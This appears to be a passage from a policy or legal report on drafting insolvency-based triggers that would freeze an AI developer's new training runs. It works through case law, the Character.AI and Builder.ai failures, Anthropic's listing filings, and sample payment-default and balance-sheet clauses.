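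The judge ruled that they did. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Testing insolvency*, the judgment rejected "a slavish focus only on debts due as at the relevant date". A company might recover from a few days' shortage of cash, or it might pay every bill for months while heading for certain failure. How far ahead to look depended on the facts. *Testing insolvency* criticises this reading for making the contract's words "about to become" more or less redundant. The UK Supreme Court later settled on the reasonably near future in *BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited and others v Eurosail-UK 2007-3BL PLC* (2013).

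That flexibility suits a judge who has weeks to hear evidence, but a trustee deciding whether to halt a training run needs a fixed period, such as six months, which the contract should specify.

In Bucci v Carman (2014), the English Court of Appeal considered another way of putting off failure. Casa Estates took deposits from people buying unbuilt property in Dubai and used new deposits to pay old debts. The court held that the company was insolvent on the cash-flow test, even though it had been paying its bills, because it had done so only by taking on new long-term debts.

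Not all refinancing is suspect, since sound companies routinely replace old loans with new ones that lenders expect them to repay from earnings. The reasoning does apply to a developer that issues ten-year notes to pay for this quarter's chips and has no convincing account of how it will repay them. It applies less well to selling shares, since the company never has to pay that money back. A developer that relies on funding rounds can be honest with its creditors, but it cannot pay next spring's bills with an investment that nobody has agreed to make. The forecast should therefore exclude borrowing and investment that nobody is legally bound to provide. The contract must also specify whether a parent's promised money counts. With these exclusions and a six-month horizon, the general test becomes very close to a runway test.

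Germany has the most precise version. In 2005 its Federal Court of Justice ruled that a company is normally unable to pay if the money it can raise within three weeks would leave 10% or more of its due debts uncovered. This does not apply if the company will almost certainly close the gap soon and creditors can reasonably wait. A later ruling confirmed that debts falling due during the three weeks also count.

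An invented developer has $80 million of debts due on 1 March and another $120 million due by 22 March. It has $60 million in the bank and expects customers to pay $115 million by then. That gives it $175 million to meet $200 million of debts. The $25 million gap is 12.5% of the debts, so the developer fails the test. If it expected $125 million from customers instead, the gap would be 7.5% and it would normally pass, unless the gap was clearly about to grow. Three weeks is too short for a safety trigger, but the percentage threshold is worth keeping because it prevents a small shortfall in a long forecast from halting the company.

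### Which debts, how much and how late

The test should count wages, taxes, rent, loans and computing bills, as well as payments that the developer has contracted to make during the forecast period. It would then cover each instalment of OpenAI's purchase commitments when that instalment fell due. The test should also count deferred pay. In *General Aeronautics*, an American case that Midpage's *In re Gen. Aeronautics Corp* summarises, the court counted deferred pay and bonuses that the company had promised to ordinary employees.

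A fixed minimum sum will be too low for some developers or too high for others. OpenAI expected to use cash in 2026 at a rate of about $10 million every two hours. At Character.AI, a much smaller developer, $10 million was more than a month's computing bill by 2026, so the company could have missed a whole month's bill without reaching that minimum. A share of monthly spending, perhaps 5%, would suit both. The contract should add together all unpaid bills. Otherwise, the developer can ask its suppliers to split their invoices so that each one stays below the minimum.

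Grace periods vary with how much a delay would harm the other side. According to GlobalCapital's *Preview Of The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement*, ISDA cut its grace period for a missed payment from three business days in 1992 to one in 2002, and cut the time for getting a hostile bankruptcy petition dismissed from 30 days to 15. Traders need short periods because prices can move during a delay. A training freeze can wait ten business days, which is long enough to correct a bank's mistake.

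But a ten-day grace period also gives the developer time to start the training run that the freeze would have stopped. Under the ISDA Master Agreement, each party's duty to pay depends on the other not being in default or in a "potential" default, meaning one whose grace period is still running. A safety clause could likewise forbid new training runs from the day a large bill becomes overdue until the developer pays it. The clause should also count late payments, because a developer whose backer pays on the ninth day every month has a problem even if the grace period never runs out.

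Disputed bills need an exception, since a supplier could otherwise threaten a freeze to collect money it is not owed. Section 303(h) excludes debts whose liability or amount is genuinely disputed, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina explains. A developer could abuse this exception by disputing every bill. To discourage this, a drafter can require the developer to put the disputed sum in an account that neither side controls, which an honest company can do with little trouble but a company without cash would struggle to do.

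The test is harder to apply to bills paid in shares or cloud credit. If an investor gave the developer $1 billion of cloud credit last year, using it to pay this month's bill is not a sign of distress. If a supplier sends a bill for cash, waits 60 days and then accepts shares, the developer has probably run short of cash. The contract can separate these cases by timing. A bill counts as paid in shares, notes or credit if the parties agreed to that form of payment before the supplier provided the service. Anything agreed after the bill arrived counts as a missed payment.

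### When the creditor is also a backer

The timing rule matters most when the supplier owns part of the developer. Suppose an invented developer owes its cloud supplier $500 million on 30 June and cannot pay. The supplier holds 15% of the developer's shares, which would fall in value if training stopped. On 29 June it could:

- move the due date to December
- cancel the bill in return for more shares
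- lend the developer $500 million, which comes back the next morning as payment.

None of these would cause a missed payment or a cross-default. The general test might not cover them either, because the debt is no longer due. German courts likewise leave out debts that a creditor has agreed to collect later. It can also be hard to tell whether an insider's money is a loan or an investment. In *General Aeronautics*, the company argued that one insider's advances were investments, and the court left them out because the dispute was genuine.

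Insolvency law mainly protects creditors, who may give up their own rights, so it reasonably accepts this leniency. But a safety trigger protects people outside the deal, so a creditor's consent should not be enough to excuse a late payment. The simplest remedy is to measure lateness from the original due date and ignore any extension from a connected creditor, meaning one with another stake in the developer. A backer could still agree to very long payment terms at the start, so the contract should treat every bill as due no later than, say, 90 days after the service.

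A fair objection is that when a supplier waits six months for its money, the developer really does have six more months to pay, and a freeze would punish the developer for having a patient supplier. Backers might respond by refusing to help. These are reasons to set a minimum sum, and perhaps to have a first extension lead only to notice to the trustee. A connected creditor's extension still shouldn't reset the due date, because the creditor can stop waiting whenever its own interests change.

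### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (Abraham, 2026). Google was one of its creditors.

Character.AI's trouble had been visible for more than a year. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the company was already considering a sale or a new funding round in August 2025. It spent an average of $18.5 million a month in 2025 and took in $2.8 million that December, according to BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?*. Its finances then improved. Computing costs fell from $10 million a month in 2025 to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, according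 to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026), a Polish report based on court papers. Revenue reached $5.3 million in August. But the company was still losing $8–9 million a month, and only one of 28 possible funders made an offer, which proved unworkable, according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают* (2026).

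Reports of the filing describe heavy losses, lawsuits and departing staff, but no missed payment. Going by those reports, a missed-payment test would not have taken effect before the filing. Nor would a cross-default test, unless a lender had gained an unreported right to early repayment. ISDA's bankruptcy event would have applied on 12 October, a date the company chose.

The general test could have taken effect sooner. At $8–9 million a month, Character.AI needed $48–54 million to last six months. It very probably did not have that much cash in August, since by its own estimate its entire assets, including its technology, were worth $50–100 million. With a six-month forecast that left out uncommitted funding, the test would probably have taken effect by late summer, and perhaps months earlier. A three-week forecast might not have shown a shortfall until October.

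Those weeks mattered because staff were leaving, and by late summer managers doubted that the company could survive the departures. In September Disney hired most of the employees and let them keep the service running during the sale, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026) reports that Disney set aside $30 million to retain the people it wanted, on top of $60 million a year in pay for 66 of them. An earlier trigger might have left the company with some of its own money to retain staff.

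At the first court hearing, on 14 October, nobody had yet offered to buy the chatbot business. The court approved rules for the auction on 4 November. On 2 December Character.AI announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, had won with a bid of $24.7 million in cash for the app and business. Other terms brought the bid's value to $32 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a technology licence. The two cash sums total $44.7 million, less than the lowest estimate of what Character.AI owed.

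The sale includes the AI models and adult users' chat histories. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that a coalition of states objected on 20 November because the contract would not oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests. The states also complained that Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder, and that its owners and funding were undisclosed. CNA names a venture fund, Octave, as its backer. The company says that no accounts or data of under-18s will be transferred. The court had set the approval hearing for 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December state attorneys general asked to delay it by a week, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

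Two details of the case affect how the test should be drafted. Families had sued over harm to children, and their claims were disputed debts until the company settled. By October it had provisionally settled with five of them. A test that excludes disputed debts would have ignored most of this liability for years. In 2024, Google had also paid $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology and rehired the founders, after which the employees took over ownership of the company. A definition of "connected creditor" based only on shares might therefore have missed Google, so the definition should include major licensees.

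### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, failed much faster. Its investors included Microsoft, and its valuation reached about $1.5 billion. In the spring of 2025, after the company had sharply cut its sales figures, its lender Viola Credit seized most of the company's cash. Press reports at the time said that Viola took about $37 million and left about $5 million. In May the company announced that it was entering insolvency proceedings.

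If those figures are right, the lender took 88% of the cash at once. A missed-payment test limited to wages and loans might have taken effect only afterwards, when little money was left for a wind-down. According to the same press reports, Builder.ai owed about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft for cloud services. If those bills were overdue, a test that included them would have taken effect earlier, unless the suppliers had agreed to wait, which Microsoft had a reason to do as an investor.

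A cross-default test would have taken effect when the lender first gained the right to demand early repayment, which was before the seizure, though possibly only by days. The general test should have taken effect months earlier, but only with honest figures. A certifier who relied on the company's original sales numbers would probably have passed the company, so the certifier needs to see bank balances and customers' actual payments.

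Naming the seizure itself as an event is also useful. ISDA's bankruptcy event includes a secured lender taking "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. That wording might not cover a lender that takes most of the cash but leaves other assets, such as the software. A drafter can instead set the threshold at a share of the cash.

### A sample clause

The following version combines all three tests. The numbers are illustrative, and "the freeze" means the freeze on new training runs above a stated size.

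1. **Late payment.** The developer is in payment default if debts totalling more than 5% of its average monthly spending remain unpaid ten business days after their original due dates, or if it pays debts of that size late three times in a year.
2. **Other debts.** It is also in default if a creditor gains the right to demand early payment of loans, leases or computing bills totalling more than one month's average spending, unless an unconnected creditor waives that right within ten business days.
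3. **Inability to pay.** It is also in default if the certifier finds that its cash and cautiously estimated receipts will fall short of the payments due in the next six months by 10% or more. The certifier must check bank records and ignore any loan or investment that nobody is legally bound to provide.
4. **Seizure.** It is also in default if creditors take more than a quarter of its cash within 30 days.
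5. **Original due date.** This is the date agreed before the creditor supplied the goods, services or money. For goods and services, it is never more than 90 days after supply. An extension or waiver by a connected creditor does not change it. Shares, notes, credit or a new loan from that creditor count as payment only if the parties agreed to them before supply.
6. **Connected creditor.** This means anyone who owns more than 5% of the developer, has agreed to invest in it, or licenses or resells its models, and any company in the same group.
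7. **Disputes.** The developer may exclude a disputed debt by placing the full amount in an account that neither side controls.
8. **Consequence.** The developer may not start a new training run while debts above the limit in paragraph 1 are overdue. On a payment default, the freeze applies to runs in progress too, and it lasts until the trustee confirms that the developer has corrected the default and passes the test in paragraph 3.

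## Writing a balance-sheet test

A balance-sheet test counts debts due years from now, so it can identify a developer that can pay every bill for the next six months but will owe more in 2030 than it will ever be able to pay. The result depends heavily on how the test values the developer's assets and liabilities. An AI developer's most valuable asset may appear in its accounts at almost nothing, and its largest obligations may not appear at all, so most of the drafting work goes into the valuation rules.

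### The legal definitions

Under section 123(2) of the UK's Insolvency Act 1986, a company counts as unable to pay its debts if someone proves to a court that its assets are worth less than its liabilities, "taking into account its contingent and prospective liabilities". A contingent liability depends on something that may not happen, such as losing a lawsuit. A prospective liability falls due later, such as a loan that matures in 2031.

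Section 101(32) of the US Bankruptcy Code treats a company as insolvent when its debts exceed all its property "at a fair valuation", excluding property that the company has hidden or given away to cheat its creditors. A fair valuation is roughly what the property would fetch in a sale within a reasonable time, which can differ greatly from the figure in the accounts. Debts include contingent ones here too, but American courts discount them by the probability that the company will have to pay. In the Xonics Photochemical case (1988), a federal appeals court held that a guarantee should count at its full amount multiplied by the chance that the guarantor would have to pay. A 10% chance of paying $100 million therefore counts as $10 million.

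Neither statute sets a discount rate for distant debts or a method for valuing a business that has few comparable sales. Judges decide both case by case.

### Eurosail

The leading British case on section 123(2), like Cheyne Finance, was about a contract that used the statute's wording. *BNY Corporate Trustee Services Ltd & Ors v Neuberger Berman Europe Ltd* (Morgan and Laver, 2013) describes how Eurosail issued notes in 2007 to buy a portfolio of sub-prime mortgages on British homes. The borrowers paid in sterling, but Eurosail owed some of its noteholders dollars or euros, so it signed currency swaps (contracts to exchange one currency's payments for another's) with a company in the Lehman Brothers group. When Lehman collapsed in 2008, the swaps ended and Eurosail's liabilities rose well above its assets, though it kept paying its debts on time.

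Under the contract, Eurosail would be in default if it was deemed unable to pay its debts under section 123. The noteholders' trustee could then demand repayment of all the notes, which would also change the order of payment. Holders of the A2 notes would no longer get their principal back before holders of the A3 notes, and the two groups would share equally instead. Suppose Eurosail owed each group £100 million and only £120 million came in. Under the original order, the A2 holders would receive £100 million and the A3 holders £20 million. Under the changed order, each group would receive £60 million. The A3 holders therefore argued that Eurosail was insolvent, and the A2 holders argued that it was not. The trustee took neither side and asked the court to decide.

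The High Court and the Court of Appeal both found no default. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Neuberger held that the balance-sheet test applied only once a company had reached "the point of no return". The Supreme Court agreed in May 2013 that Eurosail was not insolvent but rejected that phrase. According to *Subordinated noteholders strike sail*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, Lord Walker did not want a slogan to replace a complex assessment of the facts. Many lawyers had also feared that the phrase would postpone a finding of insolvency indefinitely. A creditor now has to show only that the company probably lacks the assets to meet all its liabilities, after allowing for contingencies and the time before payment.

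The A3 holders lost even by that easier standard. The last notes were not due until 2045, and Eurosail's ability to repay them depended on exchange rates, interest rates and the British economy and housing market over more than 30 years. Lord Walker called this a matter of "speculation rather than calculation". Since Eurosail was paying its debts, the court would not assume that it would be unable to repay the notes.

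Eurosail argued that it owed less because an associated company had an option to buy all the notes for a token price after enforcement. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Eurosail still owed the full amount. A developer's debts would likewise stay in the calculation if its backer took a similar option to buy them cheaply.

### Why a trigger should not copy section 123(2)

It is hard to draft a test from the Eurosail judgment. Morgan and Laver point out that a company's liabilities can clearly exceed its assets on the face of the balance sheet without satisfying section 123(2). They add that Eurosail was a "closed business" that only held mortgages, so it is uncertain how the test applies to ordinary companies. Clifford Chance warns that a creditor will need wide-ranging evidence about the value of future debts and may struggle to get it.

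An AI developer is very far from a closed business. A trustee who relied on the statute's wording would have to prove what the developer will earn from models it has not yet built, while the developer would only have to point out, correctly, that those earnings are uncertain. A trigger that used the statute's wording would probably never take effect while the developer was still paying its bills.

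The Supreme Court had good reason to be cautious, since a wrong finding would have permanently moved money from one group of investors to another. A mistaken freeze on new training runs does less damage, because the trustee can lift it. The drafter of a safety trigger can therefore use a cruder test with a fixed formula and make the developer prove that it passes.

### One company, three answers

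Accounts record most equipment and buildings at what the company paid for them, less wear and tear. Fair value is what a willing buyer would pay today, and it depends on whether the business will carry on. A break-up value assumes that it stops and sells its property piece by piece. Here is one invented developer, in billions of dollars, with liabilities as negative numbers:

| | Accounts | Fair value, business continuing | Break-up value |
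|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Chips and buildings | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Model weights | 0 | 25 | 3 |
| Loans | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Convertible notes | −12 | −12 | −3 |
| Computing contracts | 0 | 0 | −16 |
| Expected damages claims | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Assets minus liabilities | −2 | 21 | −13 |

The developer fails the test by $2 billion on its accounts, passes by $21 billion at fair value and fails by $13 billion on a break-up. Breaking up a company lowers the value of its assets and creates new debts. The developer has promised to buy $40 billion of computing, which is worth what it costs while the developer is in business. If the developer closes and the suppliers can resell the computing for only 60% of the price, they will claim the other $16 billion.

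The choice of column depends on the trigger's purpose. Owners have a reason to gamble when the business is worth little more than its debts, and the fair value of a continuing business is the closest measure of whether it has reached that point. But fair value relies on forecasts by people who are often optimistic and sometimes trying to sell shares. Break-up value better indicates whether there will be money for an orderly closure, although nearly every young developer would fail a test based on it. For physical assets, a reasonable compromise is the price they would fetch in an orderly sale over about six months.

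A developer's share price doesn't reliably indicate whether it is solvent, because shares in an insolvent company can still be worth a lot. Under the rushed plan, the hypothetical developer with $900 million of debt was worth on average $60 million less than it owed, but its owners' stake was worth $240 million because the plan might succeed.

### Model weights

American accounting rules require companies to record most research and development as an expense when they spend the money, so a model that a developer trains itself appears mainly as a cost. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for $5.93 billion or more. Very little of that would appear as an asset, although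 Anthropic's revenue depends on the models developed with that money.

International accounting standards are somewhat more generous, requiring a company to record development costs as an asset once it can show, among other things, that the project is feasible and likely to pay off. If another company buys the developer, the buyer records the models at fair value. The same weights might therefore appear at zero in one company's accounts and at $25 billion in another's.

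To get a realistic figure, a valuer can estimate the cost of retraining the model. This overstates the value of a model that turned out badly, and the estimate falls as training becomes cheaper. The valuer can instead forecast the model's income, but must then guess how soon rivals will match it. Past sales are few and hard to compare. In 2024 Google paid 135 times as much for a licence to Character.AI's technology as Disney agreed to pay for its own licence in 2026. Much of Google's payment was presumably for the founders' services, which a bankrupt developer cannot sell.

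If a sale is subject to security conditions, the test should exclude bids from buyers who do not meet them. The model weights may be worth nothing in a closure if the developer would have to delete them.

Counting weights at fair value would also create a bad incentive. A developer that is about to fail could pass the test by finishing a more capable model, so the trigger would encourage the training run it is meant to prevent. This is a strong reason to leave the weights out unless a suitable buyer has made a binding offer. Without them, a developer with excellent models and little cash may fail the test while its business is sound. That would be a serious flaw if failing closed the company, but it is easier to accept if failing leads first to closer reporting and then to a freeze.

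### Convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that the holder can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends the developer in the table $3 billion and can convert the loan into 100 million shares. At $30 a share, those shares are worth $3 billion. If the price rises to $120, the right to them is worth $12 billion. If the developer reports the note at fair value, it adds $9 billion to its liabilities and records a $9 billion loss, although it has spent nothing and owes no more cash than before.

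This happened to Anthropic in the first half of 2026. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the period, of which $72.4 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss was only $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the company finished June with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. By the end of September, the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, including about $94.3 billion of these accounting charges, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

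Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic starting in 2023, and by the spring of 2026 it valued that investment at $74.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Of that, $42.2 billion was in convertible notes. As Anthropic did better, the notes became a more valuable asset for Amazon and a larger liability for Anthropic.

None of these numbers reveals whether Anthropic's liabilities exceeded its assets. By 30 June, it had raised $141.1 billion of capital and had an accumulated deficit (its total losses since it began) of $132.9 billion, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and conclude that Anthropic was worth $8.2 billion on paper, but that would be wrong, for several reasons:

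- Some of the capital came in as notes, which are debts until they convert.
- Notes that have already converted usually add their full value at conversion to shareholders' equity, which can be many times the sum the investor lent.
- American accounts often put preferred shares in a separate category between liabilities and equity, so the answer can depend on which side the reader puts them.

Only the totals on the balance sheet can settle the question, and even a shortfall would have been poor evidence of distress, because changes in fair value accounted for $113.2 billion of the deficit. Without those changes, the deficit was $19.7 billion, or 14% of the capital raised.

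A trigger that counts notes at fair value would therefore be more likely to trip when the developer's share price rises. It would also be too lenient in a decline, because the value of the notes falls with the share price, which makes the developer look healthier. The sensible figure is the cash the developer would owe if nobody converted. Excluding the notes altogether would go too far, because holders convert when the shares are worth more than the loan and ask for their money back when they are not, so the notes are most likely to remain debt when the developer is in trouble. For the developer in the table, using the cash figure reduces the notes from $12 billion to $3 billion and turns the $2 billion shortfall in its accounts into a $7 billion surplus.

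Anthropic could also take on a large new debt of this kind, because it may issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom instead of paying some of its quarterly chip rent in cash. If Anthropic misses its revenue conditions, Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News, so $42 billion of notes would convert into shares worth about $49 billion. Because the companies agreed on this form of payment in advance, the rent would count as paid under the sample payment-default clause, but the growing debt would still count in a balance-sheet test.

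### Computing commitments

At 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $69.8 billion of this was due within 12 months and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. An amended filing on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Some of the spending extends to 2045, the year Eurosail's last notes were due.

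Most of this is probably not on Anthropic's balance sheet. Under American rules, a promise to buy computing next year is not a liability until the supplier provides it. Once a developer can use leased equipment, it records the lease as a liability, along with an asset of similar size. Notes to the accounts usually disclose the rest, but there can be several totals. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic's table of contractual obligations came to about $320 billion, while the filing gave $895.4 billion for all its commitments. Neither figure included another $150–175 billion of expected payments, because those contracts had no fixed dollar amount. A clause that referred only to "the developer's commitments" could therefore mean $320 billion or more than $1 trillion.

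Some contracts are also easier for Anthropic to leave than others. The amounts below for the four largest suppliers come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The Microsoft figure and most of the terms come from a draft filing described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
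| Broadcom | About $161 billion of equipment leases | None, except after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | None: Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, starting in 2027 |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | None: terms similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |

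The rule on cancellation makes a large difference to the SpaceX contract. If Anthropic gave notice at the start of 2027, it would owe roughly six months of payments, counted from the end of September. At the full price of about $3.1 billion a month, that is $19 billion, less than a sixth of the headline amount.

Nor should a drafter count the whole of a contract that the developer can't cancel, because the developer gets computing in return. The real liability is what it would lose if it no longer needed the capacity and had to pass it to someone else. If Pₜ is the payment due in year t, Sₜ is what another customer would pay for the same capacity, and r is the discount rate, the net liability N is:

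N = Σ (Pₜ − Sₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

A developer that owes $10 billion a year for ten years and could sublet the capacity for $7 billion a year has a net liability of about $23 billion at a 5% discount rate. The rate matters most for distant payments. A dollar due in 2045 counts as 40 cents today at 5%, but only 16 cents at 10%. The contract should fix the rate. If the test instead used the developer's own borrowing rate, the measured liabilities would shrink whenever lenders became more worried about being repaid.

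The resale price is the hardest number to estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A valuer at that time might have concluded that Anthropic could sublet its capacity at a profit and had no net liability. But developers would most need to offload computing after an AI crash, when many others would be selling it too. Some of Anthropic's chips might also be hard to lease to someone else. A representative of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

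For a safety trigger, a fixed assumption is better than a market price that collapses when the test matters most. The sample clause below assumes the developer would lose 30% of what it pays and counts only payments due in the next four years. The four-year limit avoids forecasts about 2045 and makes discounting unnecessary. It misses some very long commitments, but loans count in full whatever their due date.

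### Claims that nobody has made

Anthropic's October filing devoted 94 of its 335 pages to risks. These included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI models, which could expose the company to product liability, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. A company can publish such a warning without recording any liability, because American accounting rules require it to record a loss from a possible claim only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it.

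A trigger can require a developer to estimate what it may owe for past events even if nobody has sued yet, just as insurers routinely estimate claims for accidents that customers have not yet reported. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying pirated books, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion. It had made the copies years earlier, so a well-informed valuer could have counted an expected cost before anyone sued.

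Liability for an accident that has not happened is much harder to include. Suppose a developer's assets exceed its other liabilities by $20 billion, and one of its models might cause an accident over the next ten years that does $500 billion of damage. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the expected liability is $5 billion and the developer passes the test, but at 5% the expected liability is $25 billion and it fails. The developer fails whenever the chance is above 4%, and no valuer could show whether it is. If the accident did happen, the victims could collect at most $20 billion in total.

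A good argument for counting expected damage as a liability is that the developer with the riskiest models would reach the freeze first. But the developer would call experts who gave low estimates and the trustee would call experts who gave high ones, much as the noteholders in Eurosail disagreed about 2045. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously as a possible loss could consider every leading developer insolvent, however much cash it held. Yet the legal liability for extinction might be zero, because nobody would be left to bring a claim.

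Because a solvency test is unsuited to this risk, the agreement can instead require the developer to carry a stated amount of insurance, in addition to limits based on what its models can do. American law already requires operators of nuclear power stations to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. If the developer cannot find an insurer, the trustee gains useful evidence about the risk without having to estimate any probability.

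### What changed at the November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The public offering raised about $91.6 billion before fees, including extra shares bought by the banks under their option, according to a Turkish report, Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). A private sale of shares to business partners raised another $26 billion. Together the two sales raised $117.6 billion, none of it debt. That is nearly as much as the $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

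The other change was to the convertible notes. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon had already begun converting its notes into non-voting preferred stock. After the listing, Amazon held about 1.92 billion non-voting shares and Google about 1.77 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Converting a note into shares moves the liability into equity without using cash. Whether or not Anthropic passed a test based on its accounts in June, it very probably passes one now. But its computing commitments did not shrink, and the proceeds of the listing may help pay for more of them.

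### The valuer and the accounting standard

The developer's managers should not choose the valuer, and neither should its backer, which might prefer a high value for its own accounts. The trustee can pick a firm that does no other work for the developer or the backer, and the developer can pay the fee in advance so that it cannot withhold payment over an unwelcome valuation. Valuers often give a range, and the parties will argue about which end to use unless the contract specifies it. The cautious end makes more sense for a safety trigger.

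The contract should also name an accounting standard and a date. When new rules brought most leases onto balance sheets in 2019, many companies' reported liabilities jumped even though they had not borrowed more. A similar change could set off or disable a trigger tied to "accounting standards as amended from time to time".

Any test that needs full accounts is slow. Anthropic's public filing on 26 October lacked third-quarter results, which the company added on 2 November, 33 days after the quarter ended. A developer can lose a lot of money in that time. A deadline of 45 days after the quarter ends is realistic, and missing figures should count as a failure so that the developer gains nothing by delay.

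### A sample clause

The numbers are again illustrative.

1. **Test.** The developer fails if its counted liabilities exceed its counted assets on the last day of any quarter.
2. **Accounting standard.** The developer prepares the figures under US generally accepted accounting principles as they stood on the date of this agreement. They cover the developer and its subsidiaries, but not its backers. Paragraphs 3 to 7 take priority over those principles.
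3. **Assets.** Cash and short-term investments count in full, except for the wind-down reserve. Equipment and buildings count at the price the valuer expects from an orderly sale over six months. Money that a backer has promised but not yet paid does not count.
4. **Model weights.** These count only if a buyer who meets the security conditions has made a binding offer, and then at the price offered.
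5. **Convertible notes and preferred shares.** A note counts at the cash the developer would owe if the holder never converted it, including unpaid interest. Changes in its market value do not count. Preferred shares count as a liability only if the holder can demand cash for them.
6. **Computing contracts and leases.** The developer counts 30% of the payments due over the next four years for capacity it has not yet used, in place of any lease liability and matching asset in its accounts. For a contract it can cancel, it includes only the payments due before the earliest date on which it could leave, plus any exit fee in full. Unpaid bills for past use also count in full.
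7. **Claims.** The developer counts the valuer's estimate of what it will have to pay for events that have already happened, whether or not anyone has made a claim. Future accidents do not count, but the developer must carry the insurance that this agreement requires.
8. **Valuer.** The trustee appoints an independent firm for up to three years. The firm may not work for the developer or a connected creditor in any other role. It has access to all contracts and bank records, and where it gives a range, the cautious end applies.
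9. **Consequence.** The developer delivers the figures within 45 days of the end of the quarter, and a missed deadline counts as a failure. After one failure, it sends the trustee a balance sheet every month. After two in a row, it may not start new training runs above a stated size until it passes.

Anthropic's result would depend on paragraph 6. If its September commitments include the SpaceX contract in full, 30% of the $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030 is about $134 billion, slightly more than its cash and short-term investments, so it fails. Counting only six months of the SpaceX contract reduces the figure to about $104 billion, and Anthropic passes by $28 billion. This leaves out its equipment, its remaining notes and anything else it owed. With the money from the listing, it passes easily. If the drafter had chosen 40% instead of 30%, the six-month count would have produced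 $138 billion, and Anthropic would have failed in September, less than two months before its record listing.

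## When the backer is a parent company or investor

Suppose a developer earns nothing, spends $100 million a month and has $150 million in the bank. Its parent has signed an agreement to lend it up to $600 million on request, and has always sent more money before the developer ran out. The developer can last six weeks on its own cash, or seven and a half months with the loan. If the parent is also assumed to keep sending money as it has in the past, the developer can last for as long as the parent is willing to fund it.

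In the two sample clauses above, the payment-default test counts funding that somebody is legally bound to provide, while the balance-sheet test excludes anything a backer has not yet paid. A drafter choosing between them needs to know how much money each kind of promise would yield if the backer no longer wanted to pay.

### What the developer can compel

| Support | What the backer owes | Does it count as committed support? |
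|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | One creditor's debt, if the developer fails to pay it | Yes, but only for that debt |
| Binding facility | A loan or share purchase when the developer asks, if it meets the conditions | Yes, if the developer could draw the money today |
| Funding tied to milestones | Money once the developer reaches a target | Only after it reaches the target |
| Keepwell deed | A general promise to keep the developer solvent or supplied with cash | Only if someone can enforce it for a fixed sum |
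| Comfort letter | Usually nothing | No |
| Past habit | Nothing | No |

A guarantee is the strongest promise on the list, but normally only the creditor can enforce it. A developer whose parent has guaranteed a $1 billion bank loan may still have no money for wages or security staff.

With a loan facility, the conditions matter most. Many loan agreements let the lender refuse new advances once the borrower is in default or its business has seriously worsened, which is when a failing developer would ask for one. Funding tied to milestones, such as Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI, has a similar weakness because it arrives when things are going well.

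### Comfort letters

In a comfort letter, a parent reassures its subsidiary's creditor without guaranteeing the debt. *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (1991) traces these letters to the 1960s and explains that parents originally wanted to avoid listing a guarantee as a possible liability in their own accounts. Because the lender wants a promise that the parent does not want to make, they can argue over the wording at length, and in one case the two sides exchanged more than ten drafts.

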